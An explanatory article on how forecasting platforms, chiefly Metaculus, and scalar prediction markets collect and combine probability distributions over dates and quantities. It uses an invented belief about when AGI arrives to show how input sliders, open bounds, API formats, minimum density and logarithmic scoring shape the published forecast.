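# How forecasting platforms and scalar markets turn many opinions into one forecast of a date or a quantity

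## Forecasts that are distributions, and the ways to collect them

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets combine many people's opinions about future events into one public forecast. For a yes-or-no question, a single probability is a complete forecast. Many other questions have a date or a quantity as their answer, such as the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, software that matches people at most intellectual work) arrives, the number of people an epidemic infects, or a candidate's share of the vote. A complete forecast for one of these questions is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over the possible answers according to how likely the forecaster thinks each one is.

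A forecaster who answers "2033" to the question "when will X happen?" may mean that 2033 is the likeliest single year, that X is as likely to come before 2033 as after it, or that 2033 is the average of all the dates she considers possible, weighted by probability. If her belief is lopsided, these are different years. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates a volatile asset price and compares three forecasters. A statistician who knew how the price was generated gave its true mean each day, an optimist always answered 5, and a pessimist always answered 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the smallest squared error (5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist). But the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist beat her on relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast, 0.87 to 0.97. She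 had not been told which kind of answer to give, and the best answer depends on the error measure. Squared error rewards the mean of a forecaster's distribution, while absolute error rewards the median.

Naming the statistic in advance removes that ambiguity, but a single statistic still doesn't show how wide a forecaster's distribution is. A forecaster who is sure of the date to within two years and one who thinks X may never happen can both have a median of 2033.

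### An example belief and the vocabulary

The table shows an invented belief, which we call the example belief, about the date of an event such as the arrival of AGI. All dates are 1 January, and cumulative probability rises in a straight line between them.

| Date | Probability that the event has happened | Probability per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | |
| 2030 | 30% | 10% |
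| 2033 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 2040 | 70% | 2.9% |
| 2050 | 80% | 1% |
| 2100 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Later or never | the remaining 10% | |

The middle column is the cumulative distribution (CDF), which gives the probability that the answer falls at or before each date. The CDF at 2040 is 70%. The last column is the density (PDF), the probability per unit of the range, which is the slope of the CDF. The density is fifty times as high in 2028 as in 2070.

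A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the 80% quantile here is 2050. The median is the 50% quantile, 2033, and the quartiles are the 25% and 75% quantiles. The lower quartile is 25/30 of the way from 2027 to 2030, in mid-2029, and the upper quartile is halfway between 2040 and 2050, at 2045. Half of the probability therefore falls in the roughly 15.5 years between them, and the median is close to the start of that period.

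The mean is the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities; for a fair die it is 3.5. The example belief has no mean, because 10% of its probability is on "later or never", and "never" has no date to average. The mean would depend heavily on the date substituted for it. If the last 10% counts as the year 2150, the mean is 2049, and if it counts as 3000, the mean is 2134. The median is 2033 either way.

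One way round this is to separate whether an event happens from when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) does this with prices from Polymarket, an exchange for yes/no contracts on future events. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, traders priced a strike by 28 February at 0.20 and a strike by 31 December at 0.75. Together, the prices imply a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year and, if one came by then, a chance of about 27% (0.20/0.75) that it would come by 28 February. The low February price therefore reflected doubt about the timing more than doubt that a strike would come. The same division applied to the example belief gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median of spring 2032 and a mean of late 2037. Those are sensible numbers, but the forecaster started with a different question, and a reader who sees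 "2032" without the condition will think her more confident than she is.

Platforms run into the same difficulty when they set a question's range, the lowest and highest values displayed, for instance 2027 to 2100. An open bound lets the answer and some of the probability fall outside that range, while a closed bound does not. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, a platform that collects probabilities from its users, gives the example of a candidate's share of the vote. A range of 0 to 100 should have closed bounds, but a range of 30 to 70 should have open ones, since the share could fall outside it. Dates usually need an open upper bound. Metaculus once asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with an upper bound of 29 March 2022, and when no launch came by then it resolved the question as later than that date. If a platform closed the upper bound at 2100, the holder of the example belief would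 have to put her last 10% somewhere inside the range. If she spread it in proportion to the rest, her median would move to spring 2032.

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. If the axis runs from 2027 to 2100, the median of the example belief lies 8% of the way along, so half of the probability is squeezed into that first 8%. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10,000 to 100,000 infections takes as much room as the step from 100,000 to a million. Logarithmic axes suit quantities that could turn out several times larger than expected, for which the median and mean can be very far apart. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* examined a Metaculus question on monkeypox infections in 2022. The displayed community forecast, a median, was about 248,000, while the mean of the same distribution was about 1,729,000, seven times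 as high, and that calculation stopped at the 95th percentile. The post argued that a health planner needs the larger figure. A commenter replied that an expected value would be silly for the arrival date of a weak form of general AI, and the blogger agreed that for dates the median matters more than the mean, though the tails matter too.

### Asking and trading

In one family of mechanisms, people report their distributions, or probabilities for parts of the range, and a formula pools the replies. The most common formula is the linear pool, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines as the weighted arithmetic mean of the forecasts. If one person gives a 30% chance that X arrives by 2030 and another gives 10%, an equally weighted pool gives 20%. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) contains a proof that, roughly, this averaging tends to widen the resulting distribution.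 The main alternative, quantile averaging, averages dates instead of probabilities. If one forecaster is sure that X will come around 2030 and another is sure of 2050, the linear pool has two humps, one near each date, while quantile averaging gives a single hump around 2040, a date neither finds plausible. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that the two methods give forecasts with the same mean and that quantile averaging tends to give the narrower, more confident one.

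The other family lets people trade contracts and takes the price at which trading settles as the forecast. Traders don't have to write down a distribution; they buy if they think the price is too low and sell if they think it is too high. What the price measures depends on the contract, as *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) explains. A contract that pays $1 if X happens by 2033 gives a probability, and a market of people who all held the example belief would price it at about $0.50. A contract whose payout rises in line with the outcome gives a mean, which for a date means that someone has to decide what the contract pays if X never happens. An even-money bet with a movable cutoff date gives a median. By the same logic, if a bet costs $4 and pays $5 if X comes before the cutoff, the cutoff settles at the 80% quantile, which is 2050 in the example. A set of yes/no contracts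 with different cutoffs gives almost the entire distribution.

A price is an average of opinions too, under assumptions about how people bet. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assumed that each trader stakes the share of her money that makes it grow fastest in the long run (the Kelly criterion). They proved that the price then equals the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by wealth:

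price = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where w is a trader's share of all the money and p is her probability. Say Ann has 80% of the money and believes 30%, while Bob has 20% of it and believes 80%. The price is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40, although the plain average of the two opinions is 55%. If the event happens, Bob's share of the money doubles to 40%, so he counts for twice as much in the next market. A pool can also give good forecasters more weight, but someone has to write the formula for it.

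Other assumptions make the price much less informative. The economist Charles Manski, in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who are indifferent to risk. Such a trader bets her whole budget on one side, however slight her edge. If budgets are equal, a price of 0.50 then shows only that half of the traders put the probability above 50% and half put it below, and their mean belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in 2006 that prices stay informative under reasonable assumptions about risk, an exchange that *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) recounts. The reply seems right for people who bet small parts of their money, but the price still depends on who trades and how much money they bring.

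*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) cites work in which markets beat the simple mean of polled forecasts, but lost to polls whose organisers adjusted the average with an algorithm or had forecasters work in teams. This suggests that how a platform combines forecasts matters at least as much as whether it uses a poll or a market.

### Why honesty pays in both

People with nothing at stake may exaggerate their probabilities or not bother to think, so platforms score their forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into points. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by giving the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus'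 *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six, where the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The other rule in the table is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of that probability.

| Stated chance of a six | Average score, naive rule | Average score, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% (the true chance) | 0.72 | −0.45 |
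| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 |

The naive rule rewards forecasters for understating the chance, while the logarithmic rule gives them the best expected score for reporting what they believe. For a date, the logarithmic score uses the density at the moment when the event happens, so someone with the example belief would score ln 0.10 = −2.3 for an arrival in 2028 and ln 0.002 = −6.2 for one in 2070. This score gives no credit for probability placed just beside the right date. Some strictly proper rules do, because they compare the whole CDF with the outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits one of them to Matheson and Winkler in 1976.

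In a market, traders earn profit instead of a score, but one common design makes the two equivalent. Roughgarden (2016), in *Prediction Markets*, describes an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price it computes by formula. With the logarithmic version, a trader's profit equals the logarithmic score of the price she leaves behind minus that of the price she found. Suppose the contract on arrival by 2033 stands at 0.40 and the holder of the example belief, who thinks 0.50 is right, meets a market maker whose scale is set at $100. Buying until the price reaches 0.50 costs her about $18, which she loses if the event does not happen in time. If it does, she gains $22, so by her own estimate she expects to make $2. Her expected profit is highest if she stops there, and pushing the price on to 0.70 would risk $69 to win $56, an expected loss of about $7.

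Roughgarden shows that the guarantee holds if each person trades once or does not plan ahead. Otherwise, bluffing can be profitable. For example, a trader who knows that an event will not happen can push its price up, let a less informed trader follow her, and then sell at the higher price. A trader who already agrees with the price also has nothing to gain by trading, so her agreement does not affect the price, whereas a pool counts her forecast like anyone else's.

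### What to look at in any mechanism

How much of a person's belief reaches the headline forecast depends on what the person can express, how the platform or market combines the inputs, and which number it displays.

What forecasters can express depends on a platform's input controls as well as its rules. *Metaculus and medians* describes a monkeypox forecast with quartiles of 743,000 and 15 million. The resulting distribution had a mean nearly double the upper quartile, a figure the user had probably never considered. A trader in a single yes/no contract can express only whether she thinks the price is too high or too low and, through the size of her stake, how sure she is. A pool with one vote per person does not let participants show their confidence this way.

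Combination decides whose opinion moves the result. Ann and Bob's 40% and 55% come from the same two beliefs.

Even a platform that had captured the example belief perfectly could publish very different years. It could show the median, 2033, or the median assuming arrival by 2100, which is 2032. If it showed a mean, the result could be almost any year from the mid-2040s onwards, depending on the date it assigned to "never".

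## How a forecaster enters a distribution on Metaculus

Metaculus opened its first questions about dates and quantities on December 31, 2016. Users answer them by defining a probability distribution over a range of possible answers instead of entering the probability of a yes, as Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) explained at the launch.

Metaculus' FAQ describes a graph with sliders under it, which limit the curves a forecaster can enter. A square slider moves the curve's peak, and round sliders change the curve's shape. A button adds more curves, up to five in all, each with a slider for its weight. Below the sliders, a table lists the forecaster's median, her quartiles and the probability she has put beyond each open bound, next to the same figures for the community prediction (the aggregate of users' standing forecasts). A toggle switches the graph from the density to the CDF. At first,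 Metaculus offered the CDF view only to users who had reached level 3 or unlocked it on their profile page.

### The logistic curve

Each of these curves is a logistic component. Its CDF is

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s))

where m is the centre and s is the scale, which sets the width. Half of the probability lies on each side of m. Setting F(x) to 0.75 gives x = m + s ln 3, so the quartiles lie about 1.1 scales on either side of the centre and the distance between them is about 2.2 scales. Far from the centre, the probability still to come shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with every further scale.

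With several components, the forecast is their mixture, a weighted average of the CDFs:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + w₅F₅(x), with weights that add up to 1

Suppose a forecaster puts 60% weight on a curve centred on 2030 with a scale of 2 years, and 40% on one centred on 2060 with a scale of 8 years. The probability that the event happens by 2035 is 92% under the first curve and 4% under the second, so her forecast is 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 4% = 57%.

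Metaculus originally used the Gaussian (normal) curve. It switched to the logistic, whose tails are "slightly less punishing", according to Metaculus' *Numerical question updates*. For a curve with its median at 2033 and 15.5 years between the quartiles, a Gaussian gives the event about a 3 in a billion chance of happening after 2100, and a logistic about 75 in a million. The logistic's figure is about 27,000 times as high, but still far too low for anyone who seriously doubts that the event will happen this century.

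### The example belief in one curve

The example belief has a median of 2033 and 15.5 years between its quartiles. A forecaster who matches both with a single symmetric curve needs a centre of 2033 and a scale of 15.5/2.2, or 7.05 years. This curve fits badly at both ends, with about 30% of its probability before 2027, where the belief has none, and under 0.01% after 2100, where the belief has 10%.

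On a question about a future event, the lower bound would normally be closed, so the 30% below it has to be reassigned. The FAQ doesn't explain how. The helper code in SkillsCat's *Metaculus API*, a third-party guide for people who submit forecasts by program, removes any probability beyond a closed bound and scales up the rest to total 100%. The website's sliders probably work the same way, though the guide doesn't cover them. If they do, the curve loses its first 30%, the remaining probabilities grow by a factor of 1.43, and the median moves from 2033 to about 2037.4.

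The forecaster would see the later median in the table and could drag the peak to the left until the median read 2033 again. Even then, no single curve would match her belief. In a logistic distribution, even one with its start cut off, the chance that the event comes in the next year, given that it hasn't come yet, never falls as time passes. If half of the probability falls in the six years from 2027 to 2033, at least half of the rest must fall in the next six. The upper quartile can therefore be no later than 2039, while hers is 2045. She gets closest by dragging the peak far to the left of 2027, so that only the falling side of the curve is in range. This gives her the correct lower quartile, mid-2029, but leaves just 0.02% after 2100. Widening only the right-hand side doesn't help, because the 2039 limit also holds for two half-logistics of different widths joined at the peak.

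Conversely, if she insists on a 10% probability after 2100 and uses a single curve, her median can't be earlier than 2049. She then has to choose between the median she believes and that 10%.

Metaculus applies the logistic to positions along the question's axis, so a curve that is symmetric on a logarithmic axis has a long right tail in years. If the question writer had chosen a logarithmic axis that measures time from 2025, a single curve with the belief's median and interquartile distance would put 11% before 2027 and 4% after 2100. After the cut, its median would be 2034.4, only about a year and a half too late. A question writer who picks a linear axis for an uncertain date makes a lopsided belief like this one harder to enter, probably without intending to.

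### Open bounds and "never"

In the same update as the logistic curve, Metaculus introduced open bounds, which let forecasters assign probability to outcomes outside a question's range. In its example, a question about supersonic transport had a range that ended in 2030. A forecast earned the same points for any outcome after 2030, so forecasters could treat "after 2030" as "never". They could not enter this probability directly. Metaculus calculated it from the part of the curve beyond the bound, and expected that a later feature, multiple components, would give users almost full control over it.

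With that feature, a forecaster can move one component all the way past the bound and use its weight to set the probability of "never". For the example belief, she could raise that weight until the table shows 10% after 2100 and use one other component for everything earlier.

The open bound doesn't distinguish a late arrival from no arrival. Someone certain that AGI will come in 2110 and someone certain that it is impossible would both put all their probability after 2100. According to Ought's *Metaculus*, the documentation for a module of the forecasting library Ergo, when Ergo draws samples from a community forecast, it therefore arbitrarily places the probability that lies outside the range.

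### Repairing the fit with a second component

Metaculus' *New feature*, which introduced forecasts with several components, acknowledged that forecasters had found it very difficult to express fat tails or two separate peaks without them. The table compares the example belief with three ways of entering it on a range of 2027 to 2100, with a closed lower bound and an open upper bound. It leaves out the minimum density, a small uniform amount that Metaculus adds to every forecast.

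| Probability that the event has happened by | Example belief | One curve, matched to the median and quartile distance, cut at 2027 | One curve plus a "never" component | A narrow and a wide curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| 2033 | 50% | 29% | 50% | 49% |
| 2040 | 70% | 61% | 79% | 73% |
| 2050 | 80% | 88% | 89% | 80% |
| 2100 | 90% | almost 100% | 90% | 91% |
| Median | 2033 | 2037.4 | 2033 | 2033.1 |

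In the fourth column, 10% of the probability is after 2100 and the other 90% follows a curve centred on 2027 with a scale of 4.8 years. The median and the share for "never" now match the belief, but only about 1.5% falls between 2050 and 2100, where the belief has 10%. A forecaster who thinks of the future as "soon or never" gives too little probability to the slow scenarios in between.

The last column uses two curves centred on 2027, one with a scale of 4 years and a weight of 75%, the other with a scale of 50 years and a weight of 25%. Both centres are at the lower bound, so cutting the curves off there removes half of each and leaves the weights unchanged. The wide curve covers the slow scenarios and leaves 9% after 2100, so the forecast needs no separate component for "never". The probabilities in the column are off by at most three percentage points. The upper quartile is late 2041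 instead of 2045 because the CDF is nearly flat there, so a small difference in probability moves the date by years. A third component could reduce this error.

These settings are easy to calculate but hard to find by hand. It isn't obvious that two peaks on 2027 express "probably around 2033", and a forecaster who thinks in scenarios would more naturally put one peak near 2031 and another somewhere around 2060. The table under the sliders helps her check the median, the quartiles and the share outside the range, but she has to look at the CDF to see how she has spread the probability between the upper quartile and the upper bound.

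### From curves to quantiles

Programs can also submit forecasts through Metaculus' application programming interface (API). The version that Metaculus (2023) documented required the settings of each logistic component, not the curve. The main settings were the centre, x0, and the scale, s, both measured on an axis where the question's range runs from 0 to 1. On a range of 73 years, the single curve matched to the example belief has x0 = 6/73 = 0.082 and s = 7.05/73 = 0.097. The documented limits allowed centres from −2 to 3, which would be 1881 to 2246 on this question, and scales from 0.005 to 10, or about four months to 730 years. A component could therefore peak well outside the range, as the "never" component does.

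Questions with bounds also required two numbers, `low` and `high`, each between 0.0099 and 0.9901. The schema does not define them, and Metaculus promised a tutorial for later. The two numbers are probably the cumulative probabilities at the two ends of the range. Another undefined setting, `a`, could range from −0.96 to 0.96 and may have tilted the curve to one side.

This format constrained even people who had worked out their full distribution. The Ergo library let a forecaster write a model of the question and draw samples from it, then fitted a logistic mixture to the samples and clipped the settings to values the API would accept. A forecaster who had programmed the example belief exactly would still have got an approximation made of logistic curves.

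For a date question, the current Metaculus API accepts the CDF directly, as 201 values at evenly spaced points along the axis. With a closed lower bound, the first value must be 0. With an open upper bound, the last value is the probability that the event happens within the range. For the example belief, the last value would be 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is the probability that the event happens after 2100 or never.

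Few people have 201 numbers in mind, so the documentation suggests starting from a few quantiles. The helper code in SkillsCat's guide does this in four steps:

1. It converts each date to a position between 0 and 1 on the question's axis, and adds the probabilities beyond the bounds as points at 0 and 1.
2. It joins neighbouring points with straight lines.
3. It reads off the height of the line at the 201 positions.
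4. It removes any probability beyond a closed bound, rescales the rest and mixes in the minimum density.

The example belief consists of straight lines between a few dates, so this method reproduces it almost perfectly if the forecaster enters the probabilities for 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2050, plus 0% before 2027 and 10% after 2100. If she enters only the median, the quartiles and the two outside probabilities, the curve passes through 65% in 2040 and 76% in 2050, somewhat below her 70% and 80% but much better than a single logistic.

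Entering quantiles can also lead to mistakes. If the upper bound is open, the code stops with an error when the last quantile lies inside the range and the forecaster has given no probability beyond the bound. She can instead supply a quantile past the bound, but the probability outside the range then depends on the straight line between her quantiles. If the bound is 2100 and she enters an 80% quantile of 2050 and a 95% quantile of 2300, the line crosses 2100 at 83%, so her forecast puts 17% after 2100. She may not have meant that if she chose 2300 as a vague stand-in for "very late."

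For programs, this change can be dated only roughly. In autumn 2024, shortly before the rewritten website opened, the staff member christian told users in *Updates to Metaculus API* that code which sent forecasts to Metaculus should keep working without modification. The documentation had switched to CDF values by April 2026. For the website, none of these sources gives the date when users could first type quantiles into a table. The launch note for multiple components listed typed input as a tentative plan, provided the interface did not become too clumsy. Metaculus (2025), a review of the platform published that February, covers the rewritten site and the improved API but does not mention quantile entry, and the FAQ still explains only the sliders.

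The launch note and the FAQ also include no figures on how many forecasters add a second component or leave a curve close to its default shape, so it's hard to say how much the misfit affects published forecasts. Long-range questions seem the most exposed, because forecasters have little incentive to correct the tail. A forecaster might believe there is a 10% chance that the event won't happen by 2100, but put that probability inside the range. She loses points for this only if the event hasn't happened by 2100. If it happens earlier, the misplaced probability may even have raised her score.

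## Bins, minimum density and slope limits on Metaculus

However a forecaster enters her distribution, Metaculus stores it as a list of cumulative probabilities at fixed points along the question's range. It limits how slowly and how quickly these probabilities can rise, because its scoring rule would otherwise allow unlimited gains and losses. On a date question, these limits barely move the median but can move the later quantiles by years.

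### From dates to bins

Metaculus first maps the question's range onto the interval from 0 to 1. On a linear axis, the position u of a value x is

u = (x − min) / (max − min)

Metaculus stores medians as positions from 0 to 1 along a question's range. *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?* (RyanBeck, 2022) asked for the average yearly growth from 2020 to several later years. The question for 2023 had a range of −5% to 10%, and the first forecaster's recorded median was 0.465, which stands for 0.465 × 15 − 5 = 1.97%. The final answer, 3.47%, lies at 0.564.

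A logarithmic axis needs one more setting, the zero point z, from which the axis measures distances. The helper code in a third-party guide to the Metaculus API uses a formula that simplifies to

u = ln((x − z) / (min − z)) / ln((max − z) / (min − z))

One record in Metaculus's API documentation is for a question about COVID-19 deaths, with a range of 200 to 100 million and a zero point of 0. The middle of that axis is at about 141,000 deaths. For dates, the zero point must be earlier than the start of the range. With a zero point of 2025, as on the logarithmic axis in the previous section, 2033 is 0.38 of the way along the axis and 2050 is 0.70 of the way.

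The 201 stored values of the CDF divide the axis into 200 bins. On the linear axis from 2027 to 2100, every bin covers about 133 days. On the logarithmic axis, the first bin covers 13 days and the last one 492 days. The difference is larger in the COVID-19 question, where the first bin is about 14 deaths wide and the last is more than 6 million deaths wide.

Discrete questions, whose answers can take only a limited number of values, use fewer bins. A question with ten possible outcomes has a CDF of 11 values.

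### The limits on each bin

The Metaculus API documentation lists the conditions a CDF must meet. The guide's helper code gives the versions for discrete questions.

| Rule | Standard question | Discrete question with N outcomes | On a linear axis from 2027 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least rise per bin | 0.00005 | 0.01/N | 0.005% per 133 days |
| Greatest rise per bin | 0.2 | 0.2 × 200/N | 20% per 133 days |
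| Least probability beyond an open bound | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% after 2100 |
| Probability beyond a closed bound | 0 | 0 | 0% before 2027 |

The maximum rise has no effect on discrete questions with 40 or fewer outcomes, because the formula then allows a rise of 1 or more. With ten outcomes, the minimum rise gives each outcome a probability of at least 0.1%.

Two of these numbers have changed. Programs could once put up to 0.59 of the probability in a single bin. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, a notice to people who build forecasting bots, announced that the maximum would drop to 0.2. Metaculus made the change for fairness, because the website's controls already limited people to 0.2, and expected it to affect only a small minority of forecasts.

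Metaculus also seems to have lowered the minimum probability that forecasters must leave for "later or never" on a question with an open upper bound. The minimum is now about 0.1%. It was about 1% in 2023 if the limits on `low` and `high` in that year's API schema applied to the cumulative probabilities at the two ends of the range.

### Why the scoring rule needs limits

Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and measures density on an axis from 0 to 1, where a flat forecast has a density of 1. If a forecaster halves the width of her distribution and still covers the right date, her score rises by ln 2, or 0.69, and without a limit she could repeat this forever. If her density at the right date is 0, her score is minus infinity, and no later success could make up for it.

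Metaculus adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast to prevent infinite losses. This spreads 1% of probability evenly along the axis, or 0.00005 per bin, the minimum rise shown in the table. Metaculus limits gains by capping the density at about 35, according to its Scores FAQ. The API's cap of 0.2 per bin allows a slightly higher density of 0.2 × 200 = 40.

Users see the log score in a rescaled form. The Baseline score compares the forecast with a nearly flat one, and an earlier copy of the FAQ by Metaculus gives the formula:

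Baseline score = 100 × (ln(density at the answer) − ln(baseline)) / 2

The baseline is 1 if both bounds are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are open, which leaves 5% for outcomes beyond each open bound. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 so that continuous questions would score about as high on average as yes/no questions. By November 2023, the average score was +13 for both types.

Metaculus lists +183 as the best possible Baseline score on a continuous question and −230 as the worst. The best score matches a density of 35 on a question with two open bounds, since 100 × ln(35/0.9)/2 = 183. The worst matches a density of 0.01 on a question with two closed bounds, so no single question can produce both scores. On an AGI question with only the upper bound open, the same densities give +180 and −228.

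The table shows how the example belief's scores vary with the arrival date. It uses the linear axis from 2027 to 2100 and includes the minimum density.

| Arrival | Density on the axis | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 7.23 | +101 |
| 2030–2033 | 4.82 | +81 |
| 2033–2040 | 2.07 | +39 |
| 2040–2050 | 0.73 | −13 |
| 2050–2100 | 0.15 | −91 |
| After 2100 or never | none | about +35 |

The last row is less certain because Metaculus doesn't give the formula for it. Metaculus collects no density outside the range, so it scores an answer beyond a bound like a yes/no question about whether the answer would fall there. The +35 assumes that it compares the forecaster's 10% with the baseline's 5% and divides by 2 as before. The ordinary yes/no formula, with its 50% baseline and divisor of ln 2, would give −232. But the rule would then no longer be proper, since a forecaster who believed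 the chance was 10% would expect the best score from reporting about 24%. The first reading is more likely for that reason.

A high Baseline score for an early arrival depends as much on the axis as on the forecaster. A flat forecast on a linear axis puts only 4% of its in-range probability before 2030, so almost anyone who takes early arrival seriously will beat it. If the same question had the logarithmic axis from 2025, the example belief would score +7 instead of +101 for an arrival on 1 January 2028.

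The Peer score avoids this problem by comparing forecasters with each other. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else on the question. In the FAQ's example, three forecasters have log scores of −1, 1 and 2, and their average differences are −2.5, 0.5 and 2, which add up to 0. Stretching or compressing the axis multiplies everyone's density at the answer by the same factor, which cancels out when the log scores are subtracted, apart from the effect of the minimum density. On continuous questions, Metaculus seems to halve the result. By the formula, a forecaster with a density of 35 should get a Peer score of 816 if everyone else has 0.01, but the maximum listed in the FAQ is 408.

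The old cap of 0.59 gave bots an advantage. A bot that put 0.59 into the right bin would have scored 54 more Baseline points than a person who put in the most the website allowed.

Other proper rules need no such limits, and Metaculus considered some of them when it revised its scoring. It kept the logarithm because it wants to forecast consequential events in the tails, and the logarithm is more sensitive than the Brier score (the squared error of a probability) to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. It also considered "global" scores, its name for rules that compare the whole CDF with the outcome. In a survey, many users found it counterintuitive that the existing score gave no credit for being close, but many also found global scores unintuitive for distributions with two peaks. Opinion was fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the simpler existing rule.

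### Where the minimum density falls

The uniform 1% is uniform along the axis, so its distribution over the calendar depends on the scale that the question writer chose.

| | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum density in 2027 alone | 0.014% | 0.11% |
| Before 2030 | 0.04% | 0.25% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.27% | 0.44% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.68% | 0.30% |

On the linear axis, more than two thirds of the 1% falls after 2050. On the logarithmic axis, 56% of it falls before 2040, and the year 2027 receives about eight times as much as on the linear axis. The forecast of someone who rules out AGI before 2050 would still include a chance of AGI by then, but only 0.3% on the linear axis and 0.7% on the logarithmic one.

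For a question with an open upper bound, the helper code calculates the stored CDF as

stored CDF = 0.989 × F(x) + 0.01 × u

and the missing 0.001 goes beyond the bound. (With two open bounds the first factor is 0.988, and with none it is 0.99.) The next table applies this to the example belief.

| Quantile | Example belief | Stored, linear axis | Stored, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (median) | January 2033 | early March 2033 | late January 2033 |
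| 75% | January 2045 | late July 2045 | mid-March 2045 |
| 80% | January 2050 | September 2052 | mid-November 2050 |

On the linear axis, the same formula moves the median by about two months and the 80% quantile by two years and eight months. The CDF is flatter at later dates, so half a percentage point of probability corresponds to about two months around 2033 but more than two years after 2050. The published 80% or 90% quantile of a long-range question is therefore much less exact than its median, even if every forecaster has entered precisely what she believes.

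The API rules do not require this adjustment for the example belief. Its flattest stretch, from 2050 to 2100, rises by 0.00073 per bin, about 15 times the minimum, and its steepest stretch rises by 0.0365 per bin, less than a fifth of the maximum. A program could apparently submit the belief unchanged, but Metaculus might add the uniform part anyway, since the FAQ says every forecast receives it.

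The minimum matters far more for forecasters whose own tails are too thin. The single logistic curve from the previous section, centred at 2033 with its start cut off at 2027, leaves about 0.01% after 2100, which the code raises to 0.11%. From about 2084 onwards, the added density is larger than the curve's own, so most of the forecast density in those years comes from Metaculus rather than the forecaster. The minimum protects her from a disastrous score, but 0.11% is still far below the 10% in the example belief.

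The limit on steepness does not affect a forecaster whose uncertainty spans decades, but it begins to matter when the event is close. On the linear axis, a forecaster can put at most about 55% on any one year, and the narrowest possible forecast covers five bins, or 22 months. Suppose that on 1 January 2030 a forecaster becomes sure that AGI will arrive within weeks. She can put 20% in the current bin, and her score will be the same wherever she puts the other 80%. If she puts it in the next four bins, her median will be about 11 months late. If she spreads it evenly on either side of the current bin, her median will be right, but about half of her probability will be on dates that have already passed. On the logarithmic axis, the bins around 2030 cover about 33 days each, so the error would be a quarter as large.

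### Scores over a question's lifetime

Metaculus averages a user's scores over every moment between the question's opening and its scheduled close, to encourage people to keep their forecasts up to date. A forecast stands until the user changes it. The time before the first forecast scores 0, so a user who expects to score above 0 benefits from starting early.

If a question resolves before its scheduled close, the remaining time also counts as 0. This rule, which Metaculus calls score truncation, removes an incentive to exaggerate the chance of early resolution, though it looks unfair to anyone who was right early. The FAQ gives the example of Alex, who sees a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Alex's honest forecast of being fired by the end of the year would be 24% this week and 5% afterwards.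 Without truncation, honest forecasts earn +36 on average, while forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards earns +68, because the exaggerated forecast makes up the entire score if Alex is fired this week. With truncation, honest forecasts earn +56 on average and exaggerated ones earn +48.

AGI date questions would be open to the same trick if Metaculus averaged scores only up to the arrival. Suppose a question runs from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2100. A forecast from 2027 would determine the whole score if AGI came at the end of that year, but only about a seventy-third of it if AGI came at the end of 2099. Forecasters would gain by exaggerating the chance of an early arrival, and the published median would probably be too early. Truncation gives each day the same weight whatever happens, so a forecaster still does best by reporting the distribution she believes.

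But it also means that good forecasts of early arrivals earn almost no points. If AGI arrives on 1 January 2033, a forecaster who has held the example belief throughout receives +7, because her +81 counts for 6 years out of 73. Metaculus does have questions that last this long, such as RyanBeck's group of growth questions, which is scheduled to close in 2123.

The reward for careful work shrinks in the same proportion. Suppose a forecaster spends a weekend on the question and increases her density at the right date by 50%. This adds 20 points to her score at every moment, and on a question that lasts a year she would receive all 20. On the 73-year question, a year of the better forecast adds only 0.28 points, which she won't receive until the question resolves.

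The neglected tail from the previous section lowers her score about as little. If she leaves only the minimum 0.1% after 2100 instead of the 10% she believes is right, she loses 230 points if the event doesn't happen by 2100 and gains about 5 if it does. By her own probabilities, the expected loss is 18 points, but that is only a quarter of a point for each year she leaves the forecast in place. The scoring rule penalizes overly thin tails, but so slowly that few people would notice.

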